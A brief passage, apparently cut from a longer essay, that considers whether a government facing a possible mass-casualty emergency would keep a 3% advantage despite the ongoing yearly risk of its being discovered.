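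A government that believed millions of lives were at stake might still want that 3%. It would have to weigh the 3% against the chance of discovery, which it would face every year whether or not an emergency came.
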